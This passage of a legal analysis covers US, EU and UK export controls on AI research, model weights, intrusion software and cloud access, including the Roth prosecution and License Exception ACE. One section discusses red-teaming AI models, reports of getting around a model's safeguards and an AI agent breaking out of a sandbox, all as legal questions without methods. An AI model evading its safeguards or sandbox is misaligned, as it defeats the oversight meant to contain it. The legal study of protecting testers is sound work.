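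AI companies can have a good reason to want publication delayed, because a weakness in a model may be dangerous until the company has fixed it. Security researchers often agree to wait, but section 734.8 has no category for such a delay. A group that promises to hold its paper for 90 days while the company repairs the model could argue that its research is still fundamental because the promise wasn't made for proprietary or national security reasons. But the section also requires that researchers be free to publish without restriction. It is safer to assume that the results are subject to the EAR during the 90 days and excluded afterward, because BIS restores the exclusion once all restrictions have expired.

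Restrictions attached to government funding can have the same effect. BIS's examples include a right to withhold permission to publish, limits on showing results to non-citizens before publication, and limits on who may take part. A contract that merely reminds the university to obey export laws does not have this effect. Berkeley Lab reduces this to a two-part test for its staff: the project must not need approval from a sponsor or the government to publish, and the team must not have accepted limits on its members' citizenship.

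Under that last condition, a university that tries to be careful by agreeing with a sponsor to keep Chinese citizens off a project may lose the exclusion for the whole project. It would then have to consider export controls for its French and Canadian researchers too.

### United States v. Roth

John Reece Roth, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, went to prison for sharing military research with his graduate students and taking some of it to China. Prosecutors charged him under the State Department's arms export rules, which have their own version of the fundamental research exclusion.

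Roth was an expert on plasma, an electrically charged gas. He also owned a small share of Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a local company that one of his former students, Daniel Sherman, helped run. In May 2004 the Air Force gave the company a contract to design plasma actuators, devices that would help control the flight of small military drones, and Roth joined as a consultant. A second phase was to test the devices in a wind tunnel and on a civilian aircraft. According to Judge Boyce Martin's opinion in *United States v. Roth* (2011), Roth knew that this type of Air Force funding implied export controls. He also signed a subcontract acknowledging that the second phase was export-controlled, and the contracts barred foreign nationals from the project.

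Roth nevertheless wanted two of his graduate students on the project: Truman Bonds, an American, and Xin Dai, a Chinese citizen. Sherman objected, so they agreed that Bonds would handle the controlled data at the company while Dai worked at the university without it. But Dai eventually got access to the project's weekly reports. He also worked with a test rig called the Force Stand, which the team had built to measure the actuators. An Iranian student, Sirous Nourgostar, had access to the rig several times.

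Roth's proposal that Nourgostar take over from Dai reached the university's export control officer, Robin Witherspoon. Roth told her that the project was military but that its subject was in the public domain. She concluded that the data were controlled and warned him not to take anything from the second phase on his coming trip to China. In May 2006 he nonetheless took a printed weekly report, a flash drive of other reports and a laptop containing a proposal for a second military project. While he was there, he had Dai send him a paper with project data through a Chinese professor's email account. The FBI and Air Force investigators opened a joint investigation that month, according to *University professor is Arms Control Act violator*, an article by Kidwell, an Air Force historian.

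In September 2008 a jury convicted Roth on all 17 counts: one of conspiracy, fifteen of exporting defense articles and services without a license, and one of wire fraud. The judge sentenced him to 48 months in prison and two years of supervised release, according to the Department of Justice's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*. The Sixth Circuit upheld the convictions in January 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case that October, as the National Law Review reported.

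Roth apparently believed that his work was still fundamental research until he had a working prototype, according to the Engineering Ethics Blog (2010). On appeal he argued that his data had no connection to a military aircraft, because the team had planned to test the actuators on a civilian aircraft first and he had left before they were installed on any aircraft. The court rejected this because the arms rules cover information required to design and develop a weapon as well as to manufacture it. It was enough that the project aimed to put the actuators on military drones.

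The Sixth Circuit did not have to decide where fundamental research ends, but Roth would have had great trouble qualifying. Under the arms rules, which Stony Brook University reproduces for its researchers, government-funded work does not count as fundamental research if it is subject to specific access and dissemination controls. A contract that excludes foreign nationals is a clear example. The subject of Roth's research was public, and he and Sherman had published a paper on it, but the measurements his team made for the Air Force were not public.

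A professor who adapts an openly available vision model to guide a military drone, under a contract with similar terms, would be in much the same position as Roth. The original model would still be public, but export controls could cover the new training data and adapted weights, even while the team tested them on hobby drones.

The decision is less worrying for academics who make an honest mistake. The court held that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew his conduct was unlawful, though not that he knew the item was on the government's list of munitions. The trial judge had also told the jury that a good-faith belief that the conduct was legal was a defense. Roth had ignored warnings from his business partner and his university. A researcher who misunderstood section 734.8 would be unlikely to be convicted of a crime, though civil liability under the EAR does not depend on knowledge.

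### A doctoral student and unreleased weights

Suppose an American AI company gives a group at an American university the weights of an unreleased model so that the group can study how the model stores facts. The confidentiality agreement forbids the group from sharing the weights. A Chinese doctoral student on a student visa later joins the group, which plans to publish a paper.

The company exports nothing by sending the weights to the university if the file stays on a server in the United States and only Americans and permanent residents can open it. But if weights are technology, as BIS has assumed, letting the student open the file is a deemed export to China. The fundamental research exclusion does not apply, because the company supplied the weights for the research, and the group's plan to publish its paper does not mean that anyone intends to publish the model.

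The student probably still needs no license today. The weights are EAR99, so the group has to check only the recipient and the use. It should check carefully if the student is on leave from a Chinese university on the Entity List, since the university might be the real recipient. But this all depends on the weights being unlisted. A new entry like the one BIS created in 2025 could require a license for the student unless it exempted deemed exports.

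An is-informed letter to the company in San Francisco could immediately have a similar effect. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic barred even its own foreign staff from two of its models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied partly on section 744.22(b), one of the EAR's is-informed provisions. A letter to the company would not be addressed to the university, but the company would almost certainly withdraw the weights.

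The group faces far fewer restrictions on sharing its own findings. If the student and the professor discover that a set of neurons stores the names of capital cities, they can discuss it freely and send a draft to a co-author in Beijing, because the result comes from the research and the group intends to publish it. The company can review the draft to remove proprietary details it supplied, such as the size of each layer. But if it keeps the right to stop the group from reporting what the group discovered, the findings may also lose the exclusion.

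If the group trains the company's model further, the resulting weights are partly the group's own work, but they still contain most of what the company supplied and the agreement forbids anyone to publish them, so they are subject to the EAR. The group might instead produce a small file of adjustments to the model. If the agreement allows the group to publish that file and the group intends to, the exclusion probably covers it, even though the file works only with the company's original weights.

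Mistakes are easiest to make when traveling. If the student flies home to China for the summer with the draft paper and the weights on a laptop, the draft is excluded from the controls, but the student has exported the weights. It is an export even if nobody opens the file, just as Roth had not opened the files on his laptop and flash drive.

The group could reduce the risk by keeping the weights on a server the student cannot access and letting the student run approved experiments through a colleague or a hosted interface. It should restrict access to the weights rather than membership of the team, because agreeing to keep foreign students off the project could disqualify its results from the exclusion. Roth's students had a similar arrangement that depended mostly on everyone following it, so technical limits would be more reliable than a promise.

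### European and British exemptions

The controls on listed technology in the European Union's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 do not apply to information "in the public domain" or to "basic scientific research". Information is in the public domain if someone has made it available without restrictions on further dissemination, and copyright does not count as a restriction. Basic scientific research is experimental or theoretical work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles or observable facts, and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective".

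The European research exemption depends on the purpose of the work, whereas the American exclusion depends on whether the work is open. A group in Munich that investigates why large networks generalize from limited data is probably doing basic research, which the European exemption covers. If the group trains a network to steer drones through smoke, the work has a specific practical aim and falls outside the definition of basic research, even if the group intends to publish everything. Much AI research has a practical aim of this kind, because it is meant to make a system better at some task. Interpretability research could fall on either side, depending on whether the group wants to understand a model or build a monitor for it.

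The EU's public domain exemption covers only what is already publicly available, so it does not apply to an unpublished paper. A professor in Munich may therefore need a license to send an applied paper to a co-author in Shanghai before posting it, when an American professor would not. The license is required only if the EU's control list or an end-use rule covers the technology, which is more likely for drone guidance than for an ordinary language model.

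In other respects the European rules are less strict for universities. The exemption for basic research does not depend on publication, so research can still qualify if a sponsor has the right to veto publication. The EU also has no general equivalent of the deemed export rule. A Chinese student who opens a weights file in Munich has not caused an export, though taking the file to Shanghai would be one. A narrower rule on technical assistance can apply to help given to a visitor who lives outside the EU if the help is for certain weapons or military uses, but public information and basic research are exempt from that rule too.

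The UK has kept the same two exemptions since leaving the EU, and the government's guidance for academics explains them in similar terms. Universities are not exempt simply for being universities, and researchers who suspect that their work could contribute to weapons of mass destruction have to consider separate end-use controls. The UK also requires some foreign students and researchers to get clearance under its Academic Technology Approval Scheme before they arrive to work on certain sensitive subjects. British universities can therefore rely more on a prior government decision than American universities, which have to work out for each file what a foreign student may see.

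### Pressure to narrow the exclusion

Associations of American universities appear to have said very little about export controls on AI models in 2025 and 2026. In March 2025, COGR, which represents more than 225 research universities and affiliated institutions, wrote to the White House about its planned AI strategy. COGR (2025) asked for consistent rules across agencies and regulation aimed at specific, identified risks, but said it had no comments on the technical aspects of the plan and did not mention model weights.

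The associations have been much more active on related subjects. In comments to BIS on advanced technologies, COGR strongly supported keeping the fundamental research exclusion and opposed a separate deemed export policy for quantum technology, which it thought would complicate compliance. The same objection would apply to a separate policy for AI. The AAU (Association of American Universities) and two other associations raised concerns about BIS's rule extending Entity List restrictions to affiliates, which could affect universities' foreign partners.

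Universities' biggest fight in late 2025 was over the SAFE Research Act, part of the House version of the annual defense bill. AAU and other associations called it "problematically broad" and said it duplicated existing requirements. A November 2025 letter, also published by the association of veterinary medical colleges (AAVMC 2025), warned that the act would end all engagement with universities in countries such as China and discourage researchers from working with Chinese graduate students. The letter also opposed another section that would have made researchers with Defense Department funding report their later employment for three years.

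Mayer Brown describes letters in which two congressional committee chairmen who want tighter rules raised the case of a Stanford professor. The professor had published about 58 papers acknowledging Energy Department support, and 31 of them involved a Chinese research center on the Entity List. The exclusion allows such collaboration if the work is open, which critics consider a weakness in the policy. The Corson panel's response to this kind of concern was that little technology was lost through universities. That is probably still true of the weights and training methods for frontier AI, because companies hold most of them, but the argument is weaker when a company has lent its model to a university.

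Congress or a funding agency could bring a large amount of university AI research under the EAR through the terms of grants, without any change to section 734.8. The Protecting American Research and Talent Act, introduced in September 2025, would deny federal money for fundamental research with certain foreign institutions, including Chinese universities that support defense work. Other bills and agency rules would add security conditions to grants. If a grant restricts who may take part in the research or see its results, accepting the money can take the project outside section 734.8's exclusion for fundamental research.

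## Security testing under the intrusion software rules

Security researchers often keep a flaw private until it is fixed, so they can rarely rely on the exclusion for published work. They still have to explain it to the people who can fix it, who may be foreign. In 2013 a group of governments agreed on a control aimed at spyware that also covered many of these conversations. They exempted the most important ones four years later. BIS later added its own exemption, License Exception ACE, for tools that break into computers. Red-teaming an AI model (testing it by trying to make it fail or cause harm) involves many of the same exchanges, although BIS did not write the exception for AI models.

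### The 2013 Wassenaar entries

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use items to control. The lists have no legal force in a member country until it puts them into its own law. In December 2013, the 41 members adopted controls, proposed by Britain and France, on "intrusion software" and on systems that monitor internet traffic on a national scale. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) traces these controls to the Arab Spring, which revealed that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents.

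Software must meet two conditions to count as intrusion software. Its makers must have specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. It must also extract or change data, or alter a program's normal path of execution so that it runs instructions from outside. Debuggers and a few other kinds of software do not count.

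The entries controlled the systems used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. The aim was to control commercial spyware kits, such as the one sold by the Italian company Hacking Team, while leaving people free to exchange samples of malicious code. But the technology for developing intrusion software includes knowledge of how an attack works, which defenders need as much as attackers do.

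### The 2015 proposal and the objections

On May 20, 2015, BIS proposed a rule for applying the entries (Federal Register, 2015). The rule would require a license for every destination except Canada, with almost no license exceptions apart from exports to or for the US government. BIS would normally refuse a license for anything with "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". (A rootkit hides an intruder's presence on a computer, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the vendor doesn't yet know about.) BIS also confirmed that the entries covered proprietary research on vulnerabilities and some penetration-testing products, which security firms use to attack a client's network with permission.

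BIS later counted almost 300 comments. The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) shows 264 on the government's website, and the rest may have come by email or on paper. BIS sorted the objections into three groups: the entries were too broad, they would require licenses for a lot of legitimate security work, and the control on technology could cripple research.

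Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth, gave examples of defensive tools that the wording covered. Antivirus companies run captured malware in sandboxes, which are isolated environments built to communicate with it. Cisco had released a tool that recovered victims' files by defeating ransomware's protections. Bratus (2015) argued that this tool met every part of the definition of intrusion software.

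Martin and Willis (2015) wrote for Google that the company might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licenses, because its staff discussed vulnerabilities across borders in emails, bug trackers and conversations. They asked for a standing exception for anyone who reports a flaw to a manufacturer so that it can be fixed. Other comments described researchers who would have to wait for a license before warning a foreign vendor, and attack victims who would need one to share an infected device with specialists abroad. Lichtenbaum, Addis and Hindin (2018) summarize several such cases in *Cyber-surveillance export control reform in the United States*.

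BIS had tried to reassure researchers that they could still exchange samples of exploits, the code that takes advantage of a flaw. Bratus replied that a sample is of little use without an explanation of why it works, and BIS proposed to control much of that explanation. His group also worked under confidentiality agreements with companies, so it could not rely on publication to avoid the controls. Because many of his graduate students were foreign, private discussions within his laboratory could have become deemed exports.

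Some critics still wanted a control on spyware. Anderson (2015) filed *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce on Implementation of 2013 Wassenaar* jointly with Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and three other groups. They cited leaked documents that listed Sudan, Ethiopia and Bahrain among Hacking Team's clients, and asked BIS to limit the technology control to transfers to governments, or for military or police purposes. The control would then have depended more on the buyer than on the tool, an approach BIS partly adopted six years later.

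BIS published 32 answers to common questions, which provoked more objections. The House Oversight Committee (2016) took part in a joint hearing on the rules in January 2016, and on March 1 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker wrote to industry groups that the United States would raise the controls again at Wassenaar. Lichtenbaum and colleagues describe her letter as a promise to seek the removal of all the intrusion software controls. But the passage that the Carnegie Endowment (2016) quoted proposed only to eliminate the control on technology and to keep discussing the rest.

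### The 2017 amendments

The other members refused to narrow the entries in December 2016 but agreed to three changes a year later. They substituted "command and control" for the wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software, which made the entry less likely to cover defensive tools. They excluded products that only deliver basic software updates. They also exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".

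Vulnerability disclosure means identifying, reporting or communicating a vulnerability to "individuals or organizations responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", or analyzing it with them, in order to resolve it. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an incident with such individuals or organizations so that they can deal with it. Both definitions depend on who receives the information and why, not on how dangerous it is, so a researcher can describe even a very serious flaw to the vendor.

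Lichtenbaum and colleagues called the exemption a needed safe harbor for researchers. However, it covered only technology, not software or equipment, and Hinck thought it unclear whether the changes would help legitimate security tools that people used for other purposes.

### License Exception ACE

The United States waited almost four more years to issue its own rule. BIS published an interim version in the Federal Register (2021) on October 21, 2021, which took effect on March 7, 2022, and a revised final version in the Federal Register (2022) on May 26, 2022. The rule added the Wassenaar items to the US control list and protected security work in two ways. Technology shared for vulnerability disclosure or incident response falls outside the new entries, so it is usually EAR99 and needs no exception. For most other transfers of "cybersecurity items", BIS created License Exception ACE (Authorized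 Cybersecurity Exports).

Whether an exporter can use ACE depends mainly on the recipient. The EAR sort countries into lettered groups. Group D covers countries that are under arms embargoes or raise concerns about national security or weapons proliferation, and Group E covers countries under much broader embargoes. The table is based on the current text in eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*.

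| Recipient | Can the exporter use ACE? | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone in Group E:1 or E:2, such as Iran or Cuba | No | None |
| A government end user of any Group D country, such as China or Israel | No | Two narrow ones, for countries that are also in Group A:6, such as Israel and Taiwan |
| A private user located in Group D:1 or D:5, such as a company in China | No | Vulnerability disclosure and incident response; deemed exports; intrusion-related items for US subsidiaries, financial firms, insurers, and civil health and medical institutions |
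| Anyone else | Yes | Not needed |

The two exceptions for governments in Group A:6 are for responding to attacks. Police and courts may receive digital traces of an attack on one of the favored private users (the subsidiaries, financial firms, insurers and medical institutions in the third row) if they need the traces for an investigation or prosecution. A national incident response team may receive any cybersecurity item to respond to or investigate an incident, or to handle a vulnerability disclosure.

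"Government end user" includes government research institutes, state-owned utilities and airports, and any person acting on a government's behalf. A utility or airport can qualify if a government holds at least 25 percent of its voting shares. BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) describe an American who trains the security staff of a corporate partner in a Group D:1 country. ACE covers the staff, but the American needs a license if local officials and their consultants will also attend and controlled items may be released to them.

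ACE does not allow exports to a Group D government, even for vulnerability disclosure. But the separate exemption for technology applies to every kind of recipient, as BIS explained when it published the interim rule. So an American researcher can explain a flaw to an Israeli ministry responsible for fixing it, but normally needs a license to send the ministry a controlled toolkit for launching an attack that exploits the flaw.

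ACE also eases the problem that Bratus raised. Under the exception for deemed exports, a Chinese doctoral student at an American university can usually receive controlled items unless the student is acting for the Chinese government, but an Iranian student cannot.

Finally, a knowledge test applies to every recipient. An exporter cannot use ACE if it knows or has reason to know that someone will use the item to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system without permission from the system's owner, operator or administrator. BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance on red flags also applies. BIS added the same test to the exception for encryption products in 2022, because a company could otherwise have avoided it by adding encryption to a hacking tool. *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (Soliman, De and Nadadur, 2022) describes that change as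 closing a potential loophole.

### What researchers still criticized

The 2021 rule drew only 12 comments, which suggests that the earlier changes had dealt with the worst problems. Several commenters still found the rule too complicated. BIS rearranged the text of ACE and added examples to the definition of government end users, but it rejected two more substantial requests.

One company objected to the license requirement for people acting on behalf of a government. Businesses that pay independent researchers to find bugs would have to check each researcher's government ties before talking to them, and the company expected this to discourage cross-border cooperation. BIS accepted that some checks would be necessary but thought dropping the requirement would let Group D governments get the tools through intermediaries.

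The other request was to widen the two definitions. Researchers often share information about attacks with colleagues who are not responsible for fixing anything, to learn from the attacks or prevent new ones. BIS replied that much of this information, such as descriptions of attackers' tactics or the names of vulnerable products, was never controlled. That answer works for general warnings, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to give a foreign colleague unpublished details of how to build a working exploit, unless the researcher is doing fundamental research.

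DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) argues that ACE depends so heavily on the facts of each case that it is useful for only a narrow set of exports. BIS instead estimated that 1,010 shipments a year under the new entries would qualify for ACE and only 50 would need a license. Both could be partly right, because an exporter may qualify for ACE and still have to do a lot of work to find that out. BIS put the rule's total paperwork cost at $2,520 a year, based on 170 license applications at about half an hour each. This estimate left out the time companies spend working out whether they need a license. One commenter called it a gross underestimate, although nobody offered a better figure.

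### Red-teaming an AI model

ACE does not cover an ordinary AI model, because nobody specially designed it to control or deliver intrusion software. But a program built around a model to launch attacks might be a cybersecurity item. Like most license exceptions, ACE would also be little help to a developer that received an is-informed letter about its model.

Most reports of flaws in a model's safeguards are probably outside the intrusion software entries too. The "protective countermeasures" in the definition are techniques for running code safely, such as sandboxing, not a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. A detailed report on how an AI agent could break out of a sandbox would come closer to controlled technology, and the exemption for vulnerability disclosure might then apply directly.

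The software rules are more useful as a guide to what an exemption for AI testing would have to cover. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests unreleased American models, is a foreign person under the EAR and would be a government end user under ACE. Because Britain is not in Group D, ACE would let an American company send AISI a controlled hacking toolkit, as long as the company had no reason to expect misuse. An Israeli government institute doing the same work would normally need a license for the toolkit.

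**Access to the model.** A developer can let AISI use a model on American servers or send it the weights. Whether hosted access releases anything is disputed, but BIS addresses a similar case in its FAQs on the cyber rule. It says that an American who tests a foreign client's systems by running software from a server in the United States has not exported the software. If AISI used a hosted model, a foreigner would be giving the instructions, but the program would still stay in the United States. If the developer also explained unpublished details of its safeguards to AISI, that would be an export of technology however AISI accessed the model.

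None of this normally requires a license today, because ordinary weights and the technology behind them are not on the control list. If BIS controlled them, copying the 2017 exemption would not clearly protect AISI's access. That exemption covers sharing information with whoever is responsible for fixing a flaw, which here is the developer rather than AISI. AISI could argue that it helps coordinate the repair, since BIS accepts that organizers of bug bounty programs may qualify. BIS has also said that red-team exercises meant to find and fix vulnerabilities could be covered. An exemption that named outside testers as permitted recipients would be much safer.

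When AISI sends its findings to a company in California, it isn't exporting anything from the United States. British export controls could apply if the report contained listed technology, but the 2017 exemption protects this kind of exchange. The developer's reply is a harder case because its engineers may send AISI unpublished details of the model so that AISI can check whether a repair works, and sending those details to Britain is an export. Foreign engineers at the company may also need to read the report, which could involve deemed exports. An exemption that covered only the first report would leave out much of the work of fixing the flaw.

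Developers may also worry about what the government will do with a tester's findings. According to the R Street Institute, the June 2026 order came after a third party reported that it could get around the safeguards of one of Anthropic's models. A developer that could lose its foreign customers because of a tester's report has less reason to invite outside testing.

A weakness in one company's model may also affect its competitors' models. If an American developer warns a French one, the warning fits the definition of vulnerability disclosure because the French company is responsible for fixing its own model. Sending the same details to a French academic who only studies such weaknesses would not fit the definition. AISI would also have to be careful about passing a developer's unpublished technology to another British agency, because the EAR also cover transfers within a foreign country.

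Publishing the details of a flaw would take them outside the EAR. A researcher can therefore face fewer export restrictions for publishing a flaw than for privately warning one foreign government about it. This is a bad incentive if the developer has not yet fixed the flaw, and a worse one if the model is open-weight, because the developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded.

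### Proposals to protect outside testers

The best-known proposals for protecting people who test AI models address a different legal risk. Testers may break a company's terms of service when they try to make its model misbehave, and the company could suspend their accounts or sue them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes two voluntary commitments by AI companies. A legal safe harbor would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they followed the company's vulnerability disclosure rules. A technical safe harbor would protect their accounts from suspension.

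In 2025, Longpre and colleagues extended the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They proposed standard reports for flaws in AI systems, company disclosure programs that cover a wide range of flaws and protect the people who report them, and a shared system for sending reports to everyone affected. They considered the shared system important because some flaws carry over from one company's model to another's.

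These proposals concern terms of service and liability, and a company that adopted them would still have to follow export law. It can promise not to sue a tester in London, but it can't waive BIS's license requirement for giving the tester access. The shared reporting system could also require licenses. If an American center forwarded a report to developers in six countries, it would make six exports, and each would need a license or an exemption if BIS had listed the technology in the report.

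## Selling access to software hosted in the cloud

Most people who use a commercial AI model use it remotely, without receiving a copy. Companies sold other software this way long before they sold AI, usually without export licenses for their foreign customers. They relied on three advisory opinions in which BIS found that remote use was not an export. In 2026 the House of Representatives and the Commerce Department both moved to restrict remote access, though their main target was Chinese companies that rent American chips.

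### The opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014

In the 2009 opinion, BIS concluded that renting out computing capacity was a service outside the EAR, because the provider sent its customers no goods, software or technology. If an engineer abroad used the rented machines to design a turbine blade and then downloaded the design, "the provider of the computational capacity would not be the 'exporter'", according to the passage quoted in Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). But a program or manual that the provider sent to a customer could still be an export, and an American provider who knew that a customer was designing a missile could still break the rules on the activities of US persons.

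In 2011 BIS considered whether a cloud provider needed deemed export licenses for foreign administrators in the United States who could see customers' files, some of which contained controlled technology. BIS concluded that the provider did not need them, because it was not the exporter of its customers' data.

The 2014 opinion is the most important for AI. It concerned an online storefront whose users ran applications on remote servers, an arrangement now called software as a service. BIS found that this was not an export of software as long as users did not download it. Latham & Watkins credits the opinion with letting the industry grow quickly, because companies did not have to treat each customer's use as a possible export.

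Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) lists the conditions BIS has attached to this position over the years: the company hosts the software on a US server, and foreign users cannot download it or receive any code, license key or controlled technology.

The opinions interpret only the EAR. Treasury sanctions can prohibit services as well as goods, so an American company cannot rely on the 2014 opinion to sell a hosted program in Iran.

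### Applying the opinions to AI models

An ordinary chatbot meets Wiley's conditions. The weights stay on the server, and the user gets only replies. The model may write a program for the user, but that program is not a copy of the hosted software. The claim that access to Fable was itself an export is therefore hard to reconcile with the 2014 opinion.

Other parts of an AI company's business need separate checks. If a customer installs the company's coding assistant on a laptop in São Paulo, the company has exported the assistant, though that software is probably either not on the control list or already public. A support engineer who explains an unpublished training method to that customer has exported technology. If the company lets customers train a private version of the model and download it, the company is exporting weights.

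The opinions apply less clearly to a model's replies. In the 2009 case, the customers did the design work and the provider supplied only computing time, whereas an AI model may supply much of the knowledge. Suppose an engineer in Brazil asks a hosted model for help with a jet engine part, and the reply contains controlled technology that nobody has published. The developer could argue that the engineer created the technology with rented tools, as the customers did in the 2009 case. BIS could answer that the developer's product created it and the developer's server sent it abroad. Both arguments are plausible, and BIS could adopt the second without withdrawing any of the opinions.

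### How far the opinions bind BIS

Latham & Watkins point out that the opinions depend on the facts of each case, cover the duties of cloud providers rather than their customers, and were never meant as a full set of rules for cloud computing. An AI developer that rents servers is a customer. If a foreign administrator at the cloud company opens the developer's weights file, the 2011 opinion protects the cloud company, but the developer may be held responsible for the release.

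BIS never wrote the 2014 position into the EAR, so it could change that position in a new letter. A company that had relied on the old position would have little legal protection for its future sales. A lawsuit would also be difficult, because ECRA exempts most of BIS's decisions from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act.

Past sales are safer because of *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), in which the federal appeals court in Washington refused to let the EPA fine General Electric under a reading of the agency's rules that the company could not reasonably have foreseen. A provider that had followed published BIS opinions for years would have a strong argument of this kind, even though civil liability is strict.

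The statute also limits BIS's discretion, because ECRA defines an export in much the same terms as the EAR. BIS can reconsider whether a particular transaction meets that definition, but it cannot replace the definition. A company whose software stays in Virginia can therefore rely on the statute as well as on the opinions.

### Potential access and object code

Many people at an AI company, including some foreign employees and contractors, could open its weights. When BIS rewrote its definitions in 2016, it confirmed that theoretical or potential access to technology or software is not a release. A release occurs only if a foreign person actually gets access and learns something controlled.

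BIS's position helps developers of hosted models, because almost any online system has weaknesses that could expose its contents. A developer has not exported its weights just because a skilled attacker might steal them. The position is also fairly predictable, since access logs can record who opened a file. It does not excuse poor security. If a contractor in India opens the file with a password that the developer supplied, that is actual access, not potential access.

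The exclusion of object code from deemed exports covers only releases inside the United States, so it doesn't apply when a provider sells access to a customer in Seoul. It also may not cover model weights, which BIS has treated as technology.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. The bill would amend ECRA to let the government control and license remote access, as it already can for exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country.

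Under the bill, remote access occurs when a foreign person uses a network to reach an item that is under US export jurisdiction and physically located elsewhere. The access must be purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that the use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

The definition covers any item subject to the EAR, although members of Congress were thinking mainly of chips. That includes unpublished weights on a server in Virginia, so BIS could require a license before a customer in Paris used the model. On a plain reading, the definition also covers a French student in Boston who uses the same server, because it does not require the user to be abroad. An open-weight model would be outside the definition because it is published.

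Under the bill, providers would need licenses only after BIS issued regulations saying which items, users and uses required them. The Senate version gives some idea of what its sponsors want by mentioning access for training AI models that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction, or that could carry out offensive cyber operations or surveillance that undermines human rights. Rules based on that language would probably not cover providers of ordinary business software, but they might cover providers of frontier models, because the same model can help with both accounting and hacking.

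The bill's supporters have described present law differently. Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate version with Ron Wyden, said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when someone trains a model on chips remotely. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the bill "makes it clear" that export law covers cloud computing, which could mean that the law already does. Courts give little weight to bills that have not passed, so neither statement settles what present law covers. But McCormick's view is consistent with the 2009 opinion and ECRA's definition of an export. The bill's large majority in the House also suggests that many members thought BIS needed the power, or at least needed it confirmed.

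In March 2026 the bill was awaiting action by the Senate Banking Committee. An earlier version passed the House in September 2024 but stalled in the Senate. Latham & Watkins thought the bill had a fair chance of eventually becoming law, and advised cloud companies to plan for losing access to their systems while a license application was pending. When the administration restricted remote access in November, it used BIS's existing powers over chips rather than the bill.

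### How the November 2026 rule reaches remote access

Commerce cited ECRA as its authority for issuing the November rule without the usual notice and comment (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The public can still comment until January 19, 2027, so BIS may revise the details.

The rule adds a section to the EAR, 744.24, that requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center if the exporter knows the center will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. BIS will review applications case by case. The rule does not make renting out computing power an export.

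The rule can also apply to a data center that takes on such customers later, because the EAR define a transfer within a foreign country to include a change in an item's end use. A data center in Malaysia that starts renting its machines to a Beijing company can therefore make a controlled transfer even though no chip moves. BIS can use this definition to regulate remote access abroad without the new law.

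Chips that an American company buys and uses in Virginia are not exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. A Chinese company that rents time on them therefore appears to fall outside the new control, even if it rents far more computing power than a data center in Malaysia could supply without a license. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS close this gap.

The rule covers most advanced AI chips, the servers built around them, and related software and technology. According to Morrison Foerster, it has no exemption for products with only a small share of US content, so a foreign manufacturer cannot avoid it by building a few covered American chips into a large system.

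### What counts as significant

Computing power is significant if its aggregate "total processing performance" exceeds 12 million. A chip's total processing performance is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. That is a small cluster by frontier AI standards but more than most business customers need.

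BIS counts linked data centers together if their operator has networked them to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. This prevents an operator from avoiding the rule by splitting a customer's work among several buildings. It also makes the threshold harder to apply, because large cloud companies connect many of their sites for ordinary technical reasons. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider keeping the computing power they supply to these companies separate from the rest.

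Suppose an American cloud company has a data center in Johor, Malaysia. It rents 400 H100s to a Beijing start-up that is training a language model, and another 400 to the Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen bank. Each customer has about 6.3 million units, which is below the threshold, but together they have about 12.6 million. BIS's summary of the rule refers to computing power supplied to "companies", while its explanation of the new control refers to "an entity". The cloud company should add the two customers together unless BIS has confirmed that it doesn't have to.

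The number is the most predictable part of the rule, because a cloud operator knows what chips it owns and how many it has rented out. Headquarters are usually easy to find as well. The operator has more trouble when a customer resells the computing power, because the rule covers indirect access and the operator may never have heard of the final user.

### Recommender systems and US companies

The license requirement for data centers does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the programs that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each person. BIS explains that these do not pose the same national security threat. The exclusion lets a Chinese retailer rent thousands of chips in Malaysia to recommend products to its customers.

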